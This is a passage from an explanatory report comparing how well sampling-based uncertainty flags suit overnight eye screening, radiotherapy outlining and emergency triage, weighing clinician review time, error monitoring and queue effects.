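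| Changes to test in advance | New cameras, new screening sites | New scanners, new outlining rules | Epidemics, crowding, missing measurements |
| Time available | Hours | Usually days, but minutes if staff adapt the plan on the day | Minutes or less |
| Who reviews flagged cases | A grader the next day | The clinician who approves the plan | Staff already treating other patients |
| Keeping answers consistent | Store the masks with the model | Store the masks and save the output with the plan | Same remedies, but new measurements can change the answer |
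| Monitoring errors | Regrade a sample of accepted photographs | Record corrections and check some unflagged outlines | Follow patients ranked as less urgent |

Sampling is best suited to overnight screening. Even 100 passes can be run overnight, graders are already in place, and recalling a patient for a second photograph is a normal part of the service. The main danger is a confident wrong answer, because nobody may examine that patient again until the next screening. A programme should therefore start by having graders review every photograph, and let the software decide cases alone only after the silent run and the random checks have shown a low enough error rate.

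Sampling also suits radiotherapy planning, provided that a clinician still approves every outline. The clinician can use the uncertainty flags to decide where to look first, but still needs to check unflagged outlines carefully, because an unflagged error can direct radiation at healthy tissue. Yan and colleagues found that the sampling passes take little time, even when staff adapt the plan on the day of treatment. It is harder to find time for the clinician's review.

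Emergency triage is the least suitable of the three. Sampling from a small network that uses vital signs and blood tests would take very little time, but an experienced clinician must see each flagged patient immediately, and the department uses triage because it has too few experienced clinicians. Reviewing 20 flagged patients out of 100 at five minutes each would take one clinician an hour and 40 minutes. The time pressure could also make it harder for the manufacturer to keep the software outside US device regulation.

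A department could limit the risk by letting uncertainty raise a patient's priority but never lower it. But patients who need immediate treatment may then wait longer. If 20 of 100 patients are urgent and the software moves up another 30 because its predictions for them are uncertain, the urgent queue grows from 20 to 50. The department would have to measure waiting times as well as the errors the flags prevent.
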